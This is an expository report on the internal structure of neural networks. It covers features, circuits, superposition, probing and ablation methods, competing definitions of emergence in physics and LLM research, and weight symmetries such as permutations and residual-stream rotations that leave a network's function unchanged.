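# Emergent internal structure in neural networks: stable representations, circuits and claims of symmetry

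## What a representation, a circuit and a symmetry are

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the form of the function and a procedure for adjusting the numbers, and the procedure finds values that let the function perform some task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody writes the intermediate steps the function uses to perform the task, yet researchers who look inside a finished network often find structure there, such as a direction in its internal state that tracks whether a film review is favourable, a pair of components that together continue a repeated phrase, or the days of the week arranged in a circle. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies this structure. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey its methods in *Understanding AI from the Inside*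 and caution that nobody has rigorously proven its core hypotheses.

Such findings are much more interesting if they recur. A circle that appears in every retrained copy of a network probably reflects the task, the data or the architecture, while one that appears in a single copy, or under a single method of analysis, may be an accident. Some researchers go further and describe the patterns as symmetries that emerged in training. Stating either kind of claim requires some vocabulary from linear algebra and group theory.

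### Weights, activations and training

A network takes in a list of numbers, a vector, and transforms it in stages. In the simplest design each stage, or layer, multiplies its input x by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to every entry of the result:

h = σ(Wx + b)

A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of W and b are the weights. The entries of h are the activations, and each position in h is a neuron. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with the input. A layer with 500 neurons assigns each input a point in a 500-dimensional space, and the points for a whole set of inputs make up the layer's representation of that set.

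Training starts from random weights. A loss function L measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random sample of the training examples. One number, the seed, determines all these random choices. Two runs that differ only in seed end with different weights, and comparing them is the basic test of whether a finding is reproducible.

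Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector per token position, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own output to it. Leaving out a normalisation step, one layer does the following:

h′ = h + Attn(h), then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vector at any depth therefore equals the initial encoding of the token plus everything earlier components added, which lets researchers study the contributions separately. The MLP part is a small network of the kind described above, and it processes each position on its own. The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The better the query at one position matches the key at another,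 the more of the second position's value the head adds to the first.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, a good guess for the next token is C. Barez and colleagues describe how a transformer with two layers and no MLPs makes this prediction. A head in the first layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of C contains information about B. A head in the second layer, called the induction head, matches the final B against that information, attends to C, and raises the probability of C as the next token.

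### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, so features and neurons do not match one to one. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues popularised the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, or a fixed combination of neurons. The idea has older roots in word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word. In some of these, the step from "man" to "woman" nearly equals the step from "king" to "queen".

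How well that regularity holds depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of embeddings, GloVe, reached 75% accuracy on an early test of such analogies but fell below 30% on a larger one. The survey also separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The circular layouts of weekdays and months count against the strong version, since no single direction captures a circle. The weak version survives, but largely because it is hard to refute, since a counterexample for one feature in one model does not rule out directions for other features or in other models.

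The word "linear" is also ambiguous. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes three properties: a flat boundary separates inputs that have the feature from inputs that lack it; the feature has one consistent direction; and the vectors of simple concepts add up to the vectors of compound ones. A flat boundary does not guarantee a consistent direction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make a related point about the vectors themselves. Suppose a feature shifts activations by v = (1, 1), and a readout detects it by taking the dot product with w = (1, 1). If we change units so that the first coordinate of every activation is ten times larger, the shift becomes (10, 1), and the readout must become (0.1, 1) to give the same answer. The two vectors were identical and now point in different directions, although the feature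 has not changed. We therefore have to fix a way of measuring lengths and angles before we can speak of "the" direction of a feature.

In some parts of a network, the choice of axes matters. The ReLU inside an MLP acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes there would change the computation. No comparable operation singles out the axes of the residual stream, and features there may lie along any direction.

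### More features than dimensions

A space of 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction wᵢ, the activation vector is the sum h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … A readout along one feature's direction then also picks up unwanted contributions from other features, called interference.

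Superposition can work because most features are absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The features are independent, identically distributed, never negative and usually zero. A linear readout of f₁ can account for at most half of its variance, since f₂ contributes as much to h as f₁ does. With a ReLU readout, ReLU(h) returns f₁ and ReLU(−h) returns f₂, exactly, when at most one of them is nonzero. If each is nonzero with probability p, both are nonzero with probability p², and the share of variance that the ReLU readout leaves unexplained goes to zero as p shrinks. Whether one dimension can hold two features therefore depends on the kind of readout allowed.

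Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition. If two features in a two-dimensional space lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the feature directions do not overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by overlapping feature directions and successful recovery of the features, without reference to neurons. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks. For large language models it remains a widely held hypothesis. It motivates the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

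### Reading activations and changing them

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a layer's activations to predict a property the researcher chose in advance. If it succeeds on examples it has not seen, the property is readable from that layer. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues tried this on a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from move sequences alone. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. A researcher who had tried only the first pair of labels might have concluded that the network had no linear encoding of the board.

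A probe may also score well because it is flexible enough to fit noise, so Hewitt and Liang introduced a control that trains the same probe on random labels. The probe's accuracy on the real labels counts as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds its accuracy on the random ones.

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. Researchers usually plot the first two or three components to make an internal circle or grid visible. Because PCA ranks directions by variance, its results depend on the units of each axis, and multiplying one axis by ten may well make that axis dominate the plot.

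Both techniques leave the network unchanged, so neither can establish that the network uses what they find. A layer may carry leftover information that no later layer uses. A probe may also detect a property that merely correlates with the intended one. To get evidence of use, researchers intervene by changing activations partway through a computation and observing the output.

Ablation removes something. In its crudest form the researcher sets a component's output to zero or to its average value. A finer version, amnesic probing, removes only the part of the activation that lies along a probe's direction w,

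h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and then measures how much worse the network performs. Activation patching replaces something. The researcher runs the network on one input, saves the activation of a component S, runs the network on a second input, and inserts the saved activation h̃ at the same place. With M as a score for the output, such as the margin by which the network prefers one answer over another, the effect of the patch on the second input x is

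s = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S set to h̃))

If the output for the second input moves towards the answer for the first, that component carried information on which the answer depends.

Interventions can also mislead. Barez and colleagues note that unchanged performance after an ablation does not prove that the network did not use the information, because a second copy elsewhere may have compensated for the loss. Erasing one property can damage others that share its direction, and a drop in performance is then weaker evidence that the network used the erased property.

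### Groups, invariance and equivariance

A square photograph can be rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and still fill the same square. These four rotations form a group, which is a set of transformations that includes the combination of any two members, a member that changes nothing, and an inverse that undoes each member. For example, rotating by 90 degrees and then by 270 leaves the photograph unchanged. A group acts on a set when its elements transform the members of that set, and applying two elements in succession has the same effect as applying their combination. Here the group acts on images by moving their pixels.

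Let g stand for any of the turns, x for an image and gx for the turned image. A function f is invariant if

f(gx) = f(x)

for every g and every x. A classifier that answers "cat" whichever way up the photograph is, and does the same for every other image and label, is invariant to quarter-turns. A function is equivariant if

f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x)

where ρ(g) is a fixed transformation of the output that depends on g alone. Consider a function that returns the position (a, b) of the cat's nose, measured from the centre of the picture. Turn the picture a quarter-turn anticlockwise and the output becomes (−b, a). The matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) performs this change for every picture, and four applications of it bring every point back to where it began. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) does nothing.

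The equation constrains the function because the same matrix ρ(g) must work for every input. If each picture could have its own matrix, almost any function would satisfy the equation. In algebra, matrices that combine as the group elements do, so that ρ(g₁g₂) = ρ(g₁)ρ(g₂), are called a representation of the group. This meaning is unrelated to a network's representation of its inputs. The smallest building blocks of group representations, called irreducible representations or irreps, matter for networks that learn arithmetic.

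### Where a symmetry can lie

Claims about "symmetry in a neural network" may concern any of four things. The training data may be symmetric, meaning that transforming every example gives back the same collection of examples. The weights may have a parameter symmetry, meaning that some changes to them leave the network's input-output function unchanged. The input-output function may be invariant or equivariant. The internal representation at a particular layer may also be invariant or equivariant. A network with one input and three hidden neurons is enough to show that none of these properties implies another.

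Let the group consist of doing nothing and of flipping the sign of x. The training inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the target for each is its absolute value, so the data are perfectly symmetric under the flip. Suppose that the hidden activations are

h = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(2x − 5))

and that the output is h₁ + h₂ + c·h₃ for some number c. The first two terms add up to |x|. The third neuron is zero on all four training inputs, so the network fits the data without error whatever c may be.

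With c = 1, the output is 4 at x = 3 and 3 at x = −3, so the function is not symmetric, even though the data are symmetric and the fit is perfect. Plain gradient descent would never correct this, because a neuron that is inactive on every training example receives no gradient, so c keeps the value set by the random seed.

With c = 0 the output is |x| everywhere, so the function is exactly invariant, but the hidden layer is not even equivariant. Flipping x from −1 to 1 changes h from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0), while flipping it from −3 to 3 changes h from (0, 3, 0) to (3, 0, 1). A matrix that performed the first change would send (0, 3, 0) to (3, 0, 0), so no single matrix can perform both. The third neuron also carries information that the network does not use. A probe could read from it whether x exceeds 2.5, but ablating it would not change the output.

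The weights have a symmetry for every value of c. Exchanging the first and third neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. This is true whether the function is even or lopsided, so the symmetry doesn't determine how the function responds to a flipped input.

Under extra conditions, a symmetry of the training data can carry over to a network's weights. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, describe such a case for two-layer ReLU networks. If a group maps the training data onto itself and the first layer's starting weights are invariant under that group, the layer's weights stay invariant under it at every later step of gradient descent. The result depends heavily on the second condition, which randomly drawn starting weights generally do not satisfy.

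### Three senses of "stable"

A structure is stable across seeds if retraining the network from another random start produces it again. It is stable across training if, once formed, it remains in later checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). A structure can have one kind of stability without the other. In the three-neuron network, c stays constant during training but takes a new value with a new seed. A structure could also appear at the same stage of every run and later disappear from all of them, which would make it stable across seeds but not across training.

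The third sense concerns the method of analysis. PCA and a simple subtraction of averages (the mean activation for inputs with a property minus the mean for inputs without it) can return different directions from the same activations, and a finding that appears under only one of them may owe more to the method than to the network. Some tools also involve randomness of their own. Barez and colleagues propose to measure this by running a method K times with different seeds, comparing the sets of features or circuits F₁, …, F_K that it returns, and averaging a similarity score over all pairs:

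stability = (1 / K(K − 1)) · Σ Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ), summed over i ≠ j

The seed in this formula can be the tool's, with the network held fixed. An SAE, for example, is a network that starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same activations can return different dictionaries. A low score in that case is a result about the SAE. Testing whether a retrained network would contain the same features requires a separate experiment.

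## What it takes to call internal structure emergent

A structure can reappear in every retrained network without being emergent, because the network's designers may have built it in or it may follow trivially from the data. Calling a structure "emergent" adds a claim about how it relates to its parts, and researchers disagree about what that claim is. Machine learning researchers took the word from physics and the philosophy of science, and now also use it for sudden jumps in test scores.

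### New properties at larger scales

Most accounts of emergence go back to *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Anderson (1972). He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. He argued that the behaviour of a large collection of particles cannot simply be extrapolated from the behaviour of a few, and that each level of complexity needs its own concepts.

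Anderson's leading example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip. The laws of physics are the same for the pyramid and its mirror image, and the nitrogen atom tunnels between the two shapes about 30 billion times per second. A stationary state is an equal mixture of both shapes, so it has the full symmetry of the laws. Heavier molecules of the same shape invert more slowly or not measurably at all, and a sugar molecule with about 40 atoms keeps its handedness. Crystals lack a different symmetry, because the laws are the same at every point in space while a crystal has a lattice of special points. Anderson's general rule is that a large system usually has less symmetry than the laws that govern it, which physicists call broken symmetry, so size alone is no reason to expect more symmetry.

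Such changes are strictly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. Ten particles moving around each other have no rigorously defined shape, and describing an atomic nucleus as "football-shaped" becomes more accurate as the nucleus grows.

Philosophers have tried to define emergence without reference to any particular science. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines a weakly emergent property as a large-scale property that follows from the small-scale facts but can be derived from them only by simulation. Bedau's later paper *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* illustrates the idea with cellular automata, grids of cells that update by a simple rule.

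Trained networks meet this condition too easily. In general, nobody can work out the final weights without running the training, so even accidental noise in the activations would qualify. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* adds a second condition to address this: the large-scale states must also be compressible, meaning roughly that a short description can replace a long record of them. For example, seven evenly spaced points on a circle can be described briefly, unlike a list of random coordinates.

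### Abilities absent in small models

Researchers who study large language models use the word differently. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near the level of random guessing until the models reach some threshold of scale, then rises well above that level. One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3, a family of language models from 2020, scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, another family, improved sharply at 68 billion.

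The definition compares the behaviour of different models and does not mention internal structure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Rogers and Luccioni, who found that "emergent" is also used for properties that a model shows without explicit training, properties that it learned from its training data, and sharp, unpredictable changes. An ability that a model picks up gradually from text would be emergent in the first sense but not the third.

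Sharpness is also the part of the definition most open to doubt. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that a smooth improvement can look like a jump because of how researchers score it. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent. If a ten-token answer scores 1 when every token is right and 0 otherwise, the expected score is p¹⁰.

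| Accuracy per token (p) | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Exact match (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Both columns describe the same answers, but the middle one falls in proportion to 1 − p, while the right-hand one stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. In the full version of the argument, the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters n, ℓ(n) = (n/c)^α with α negative. The probability of a correct token is then exp(−ℓ(n)), and that of a perfect answer with T tokens is exp(−Tℓ(n)). This formula has no threshold, but the apparent jump gets steeper as answers get longer. Small test sets exaggerate the jump further. At p = 0.50, a model would score exactly zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

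Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they replaced exact match with token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to change to correct an answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tests, they found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed there. Finally, they deliberately produced "emergence" in image networks. The networks' reconstruction error fell smoothly with size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff jumped.

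Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of independent errors is false. If a model's errors cluster in the same answers, exact match at p = 0.80 could be anywhere up to 0.80 instead of 0.11. They also limit their conclusion to some of the claimed abilities and do not deny that language models could have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

One reply is that exactness matters. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7000. Edit distance may be a poor measure of competence in arithmetic. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it does not show that anything changed abruptly inside the model. A calculator that goes from 80% to 99% accuracy per digit becomes useful rather suddenly, even though its inner workings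 may have improved gradually.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the metric argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already falling at scales where accuracy was still flat. They still considered the explanation incomplete, because jumps also occur in classification tasks, which don't require getting every part of a long answer right. But multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1.

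Berti and colleagues also list tasks in which the jump remained under metrics that give partial credit, including translation from French to English. The translation example is weaker evidence than it seems because the metric was BLEU, which compares short word sequences in the output with those in a reference translation. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU drops sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly.

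The evidence from continuous measures is better. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On some tests, performance stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a certain value, then rose. The pattern persisted when they scored the probability the model gave the correct answer. With the same training corpus and architecture, models of different sizes but equal loss performed equally well, so it may be better to plot performance against loss than against size. Berti and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Gu and colleagues mixed synthetic biographies into web text. The amount a model memorised changed abruptly both as they varied its size and as they varied the share of biographies. These changes appeared in the validation loss,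 which has no pass/fail cutoff.

A scaling curve based on one run per model size can also look sharp or smooth depending on the random seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on small transformers trained on tasks such as addition and tested on longer examples than those in training. Berti and colleagues put the number of runs at 200 to 250 per model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that generalised well and one that generalised poorly. The probability that a run would generalise well rose gradually with size. In a second setup, with 80 seeds of partly reinitialised language models, the runs still formed more than one cluster when measured by a continuous loss.

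A similar randomness affects the timing of abilities within a training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses the Pythia language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared suddenly and at unpredictable times, when the model learned the attention patterns that the task needs. This is more informative than a scaling curve, because it ties a change in behaviour to a change in the network. (Induction heads also form suddenly in training, and networks that learn arithmetic sometimes generalise long after they have fitted their examples, which researchers call grokking.)

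By contrast, Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on another six, and found no sharp transition on any benchmark. The two results are compatible, because if many models each improve suddenly but at different points, their pooled curve is smooth. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps, and that it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism.

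### A shorter description that still predicts

Because that question is open, some researchers have dropped jumps as a criterion. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, return to the older usage and ask for a compressed, higher-level description that predicts what the system does. Their model case is fluid dynamics, where an engineer who knows a fluid's mass and pressure can predict its flow without knowing the position of any molecule, because the bulk quantities "screen off" the molecular detail. This example requires no sudden change. Conversely, a program that lacks its final loop fails completely, and adding the loop makes its performance jump, but the concept of emergence isn't needed to explain that jump.

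Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, some of which should hold before internal structure is called emergent: a new organisation that appears as the number of components grows, a phase transition, compressed internal representations that the system exploits, a new internal "alphabet" of basic elements, and generalisation to different tasks. They add that learning systems pose a difficulty of their own, because training adjusts every weight individually to fit very rich data, whereas complex structure in a gas arises from simple, nearly identical parts. What looks like self-organisation in a neural network may therefore be a form of programming carried out through training. Good test scores don't show which of the two has occurred, and Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence of emergence in language models incomplete.

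Krakauer and colleagues' discussion of the Othello network shows how demanding the criterion is. The network's internal board is a plausible case of emergence, since describing 64 squares takes far less space than listing activations. But two doubts remain, even though a probe can read the board with high accuracy. Another study argued that the network relied on many heuristics, which would make the description less compact than it seemed, and Krakauer and colleagues regarded the evidence that the network uses the board to predict moves as weak.

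This definition fits internal structure better than the others. Consider a layer with 500 neurons that encodes the day of the week. If the seven days lie on a circle, a single angle, 2πd/7 for day d, could replace 500 activations, and "three days later" would be a rotation by 6π/7. The description is useful only if a researcher can predict the network's answers from the angle alone, including after someone changes the angle. Krakauer and colleagues do not specify how short a description has to be or how well it has to predict, so applying the criterion requires judgement.

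### Emergent symmetry in physics

Physicists call a symmetry emergent when the large-scale behaviour of a system has it but the small-scale rules do not. Anderson's crystal is the reverse case, since it has less symmetry than the laws that govern it.

A random walk on a square grid is a simple example. At each step a walker moves one unit north, south, east or west, each with probability 1/4. A quarter-turn of the grid leaves this rule unchanged, but a turn by 45 degrees does not. To study many steps at once, we can use the characteristic function φ, which is the average of exp(i(kx·x + ky·y)) over all possible displacements (x, y). It contains the same information as the probability distribution, and its values for small kx and ky describe the distribution's large-scale shape. For one step,

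φ(kx, ky) = (cos kx + cos ky)/2 = 1 − (kx² + ky²)/4 + (kx⁴ + ky⁴)/48 − …

The quadratic term contains kx² + ky², the squared length of the vector (kx, ky), so for a given length it is the same in all directions. The next term depends on direction because it contains kx⁴ + ky⁴, which for a vector of length 1 equals 1 along a grid axis and 1/2 along a diagonal.

The characteristic function of N independent steps is φ raised to the power N. Since the typical distance from the start grows as √N, we measure displacement in units of √N, which means replacing kx and ky by kx/√N and ky/√N. The logarithm of the characteristic function is then

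−(kx² + ky²)/4 + (1/N)·[(kx⁴ + ky⁴)/48 − (kx² + ky²)²/32] + …

The leading direction-dependent term has a factor of 1/N, and the omitted terms shrink even faster. For large N, this leaves a bell-shaped distribution that is the same in every direction. The speed of convergence can be checked with the average fourth power of the displacement. The ratio of its value along a grid axis to its value along a diagonal is (3N − 1)/(3N − 2), and would be exactly 1 for a perfectly round distribution. The ratio is 2 after one step, about 1.036 after ten and about 1.003 after a hundred.

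The walker still stands on a grid point at every moment. Only quarter-turns and mirror reflections are exact symmetries, but full rotational symmetry holds approximately if we ignore details as small as the grid spacing.

The roundness also depends on the symmetry of the original rule. If the walker moves east or west with total probability 0.6 and north or south with total probability 0.4, the quadratic term becomes 0.3kx² + 0.2ky², and the distribution stays oval however long the walk lasts. Quarter-turn symmetry makes the two coefficients equal and rules out a term in kx·ky, so any dependence on direction can first appear in the fourth-order term, whose effect fades as the walk gets longer.

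### What would count as "large scale" in a network

The random walk has a number N that we can increase, a way of ignoring small details, and a predicted rate at which the asymmetry disappears. A claim that a neural network has an emergent symmetry in the same sense would need all three.

Width, the number of neurons per layer, is a natural candidate for N. Researchers could train networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 neurons per layer and measure whether their deviation from exact equivariance keeps shrinking. If it levelled off at 5%, the network would have an approximate symmetry, but not one that emerges at large scale. N could also be the number of training examples or training steps. "Scale" in the loose sense used for language models is unsuitable. Krakauer and colleagues observe that it bundles together many interdependent parameters and a huge body of text, whereas temperature, the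 usual variable in a physical phase transition, is one number.

A counterpart for ignoring small details is harder to find. On a grid, one can average over neighbouring points, but the neurons of a fully connected layer have no neighbours. Projecting the activations onto a few principal components also discards detail, but the result depends on how each axis is scaled. Some analysts first whiten the data, rescaling it so that the variance is the same in every direction. Whitening would make even the lopsided walk's oval distribution round, and that roundness would come from the rescaling.

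Experiments on networks of a single size cannot settle whether a symmetry emerges in the physicist's sense. They can test the weaker claim that a trained network has a symmetry its architecture does not impose, and this is what "emergent symmetry" means from here on.

### Five checks for a claimed symmetry

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing claims of emergent abilities by changing the metric, analysing parts of the test set separately, changing the prompt, and looking for the mechanism. For example, pooling easy and hard questions can create a threshold that neither group shows. Berti and colleagues summarise work by Lu and colleagues, who found that four model families did little better than guessing on 20 of 22 tasks when the prompt contained no worked examples.

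Claims of symmetry call for a somewhat different list of five checks. These are this report's own working test, not a standard in the field. The example throughout is a hypothetical claim that a layer with 500 neurons represents the seven days of the week symmetrically.

1. The claim names the symmetry. It should specify the group, what the group acts on, and whether the symmetry concerns the data, the weights, the input-output function or a representation. Here the group could consist of the seven shifts that move every day forward by the same number of days, and the claim would be that h(gx) ≈ ρ(g)h(x) for the layer's activations h. It should also come with a measure of error, such as the length of h(gx) − ρ(g)h(x) divided by the length of h(gx).

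2. The architecture does not impose it. The simplest control is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. If the symmetry is already present there, training did not produce it.

3. It exceeds a null baseline. This check is easy to underestimate. For any seven linearly independent vectors, some matrix sends each vector to the next and the last to the first. Seven random points in a 500-dimensional space are practically certain to be linearly independent, so meaningless activations would satisfy the equation exactly. A stricter claim is that the days appear in calendar order around a circle in some plane. Seven points have 360 possible circular orders if direction and starting point do not matter, so random points would pass with probability 1/360. But someone who searched 100 independent planes would find a match by luck about 24% of the time, and the baseline has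 to include that search.

4. It recurs across runs. The circle may lie in a different plane after retraining, provided that the same symmetry is there. Since runs can fall into distinct clusters, as in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the share of successful runs is more informative than a single example or an average. Even ten successes in ten runs leave some doubt, because they are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 74%.

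5. The network uses it. Removing the plane of the circle and observing worse answers is a start. A sharper test rotates the activations by one-seventh of a turn within that plane. If the network previously answered "Wednesday" when asked for the day two days after Monday, it should now answer "Thursday", and corresponding changes should occur for the other days.

### Four sources of a symmetry

A symmetry that passes all five checks may come from the architecture, the data, the training target or the optimisation, and each possible cause needs its own control.

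The architecture can impose a symmetry. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so, except near the edges, shifting the image shifts the activations by the same amount whatever the weights are. Such a symmetry fails the second check. An architecture may instead only make a symmetry more likely. Researchers would then have to train networks with a different design and compare the results.

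Data can be symmetric because of what they depict. Microscope images of cells, for example, have no preferred orientation, while street scenes usually have the sky at the top. To test whether a network's symmetry comes from its data, one can retrain the network on a version of the data without the symmetry, say with every cell turned so that its longest axis is vertical.

A network trained to add has the same target output for (a, b) and (b, a), so swapping the two numbers is a symmetry of the task. Replacing the sums with random answers, assigned separately to each ordered pair, removes this symmetry from the targets but leaves the set of inputs symmetric. If a symmetry in the network's internal structure disappears when the network is trained on the random answers, it came from the targets.

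Optimisation matters when many sets of weights fit the data equally well. In the three-neuron network, for example, plain gradient descent leaves the weight c at its random starting value. Many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The loss gives no gradient to oppose this shrinkage for c, so c goes to zero, and the network's response to positive and negative inputs becomes symmetric even far outside the training data. The control is to retrain without weight decay, and in this example the symmetry then goes away, although the data and the target are perfectly symmetric in both cases.

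## Weight changes that leave a network's behaviour the same

Retraining a network with a new seed gives different weights, but because of parameter symmetries, different weights can produce the same behaviour. These symmetries come from the architecture and exist before training, so they fail the second check and do not count as emergent. They still matter because they determine which differences between two trained networks are meaningful, and because they influence training.

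### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

Consider a network with one input, two ReLU units and no biases:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x)

The incoming weights are (1, −1) and the outgoing weights are (3, 2). The output is 6 at x = 2 and 4 at x = −2. If we list the two units in the opposite order, the incoming weights become (−1, 1) and the outgoing weights (2, 3). Every weight has changed, but the output is the same sum with its terms swapped.

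In a wider layer, a permutation matrix P does the reordering. If W₁ and b₁ are the layer's weights and W₂ is the next layer's matrix, the new weights are

W₁′ = PW₁, b₁′ = Pb₁, W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ

This works because the activation function acts on every entry in the same way, so reordering the entries before or after applying it gives the same result, and Pᵀ then undoes P. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, or about 10^1166. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) give the count for three such layers as 10^3498, compared with at most 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

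ReLU units have a second symmetry, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. We can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and its outgoing weights by 1/c without changing the network's output. With c = 6, the first unit in the example has an incoming weight of 6 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. At x = 2, its activation rises from 2 to 12, but it still contributes 6 to the output. A negative c does not work, because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z).

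The survey by Zhao and colleagues cites a proof that reordering and rescaling are the only weight changes that preserve a two-layer ReLU network's behaviour, except in a degenerate case where two units switch on and off along the same boundary. Deeper ReLU networks can have additional, hidden symmetries, and nobody has a complete list of symmetries for most architectures.

### Rotations inside a transformer

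Transformers allow larger weight changes that leave behaviour the same. An attention head scores a pair of positions by the dot product of a query q and a key k. If we multiply all queries by an invertible matrix M and all keys by the transpose of its inverse, the two matrices cancel in the dot product and every score stays the same. Some models encode word order by rotating queries and keys, which restricts the choice of M. We can change a head's values and its output matrix together in a similar way.

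We can rotate the whole residual stream. Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR = I. To turn every vector h in the stream into Rh, we replace each matrix W that writes to the stream, including the initial encoding of the tokens, with RW, and each matrix W that reads from it with WRᵀ. A component that reads from the stream then computes WRᵀRh = Wh, as before, and adds a rotated copy of its old output to the stream. R must be the same at every layer because all layers share one stream.

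Without normalisation, any invertible matrix could replace R, with its inverse replacing Rᵀ. Normalisation narrows the choice. Root-mean-square normalisation divides h by a multiple of its length, which a rotation does not change. It usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. This step depends on the axes, so we must first merge the gains into the matrices that read the result. Layer normalisation also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Only rotations that map the line along that direction onto itself then leave the network's function unchanged.

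### Why some layers have preferred axes

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, give a general recipe for finding such symmetries. For an activation function σ, they collect all invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x

The intertwiner group of an activation function σ is the set of invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. If we multiply a layer's incoming weights and biases by A, its output is multiplied by B, and we can cancel B in the next layer's weights. Each A therefore gives a parameter symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves the network's behaviour the same. With no activation function, the group contains every invertible matrix. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, it contains only reorderings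 of the neurons, and for ReLU it contains reorderings combined with positive rescalings.

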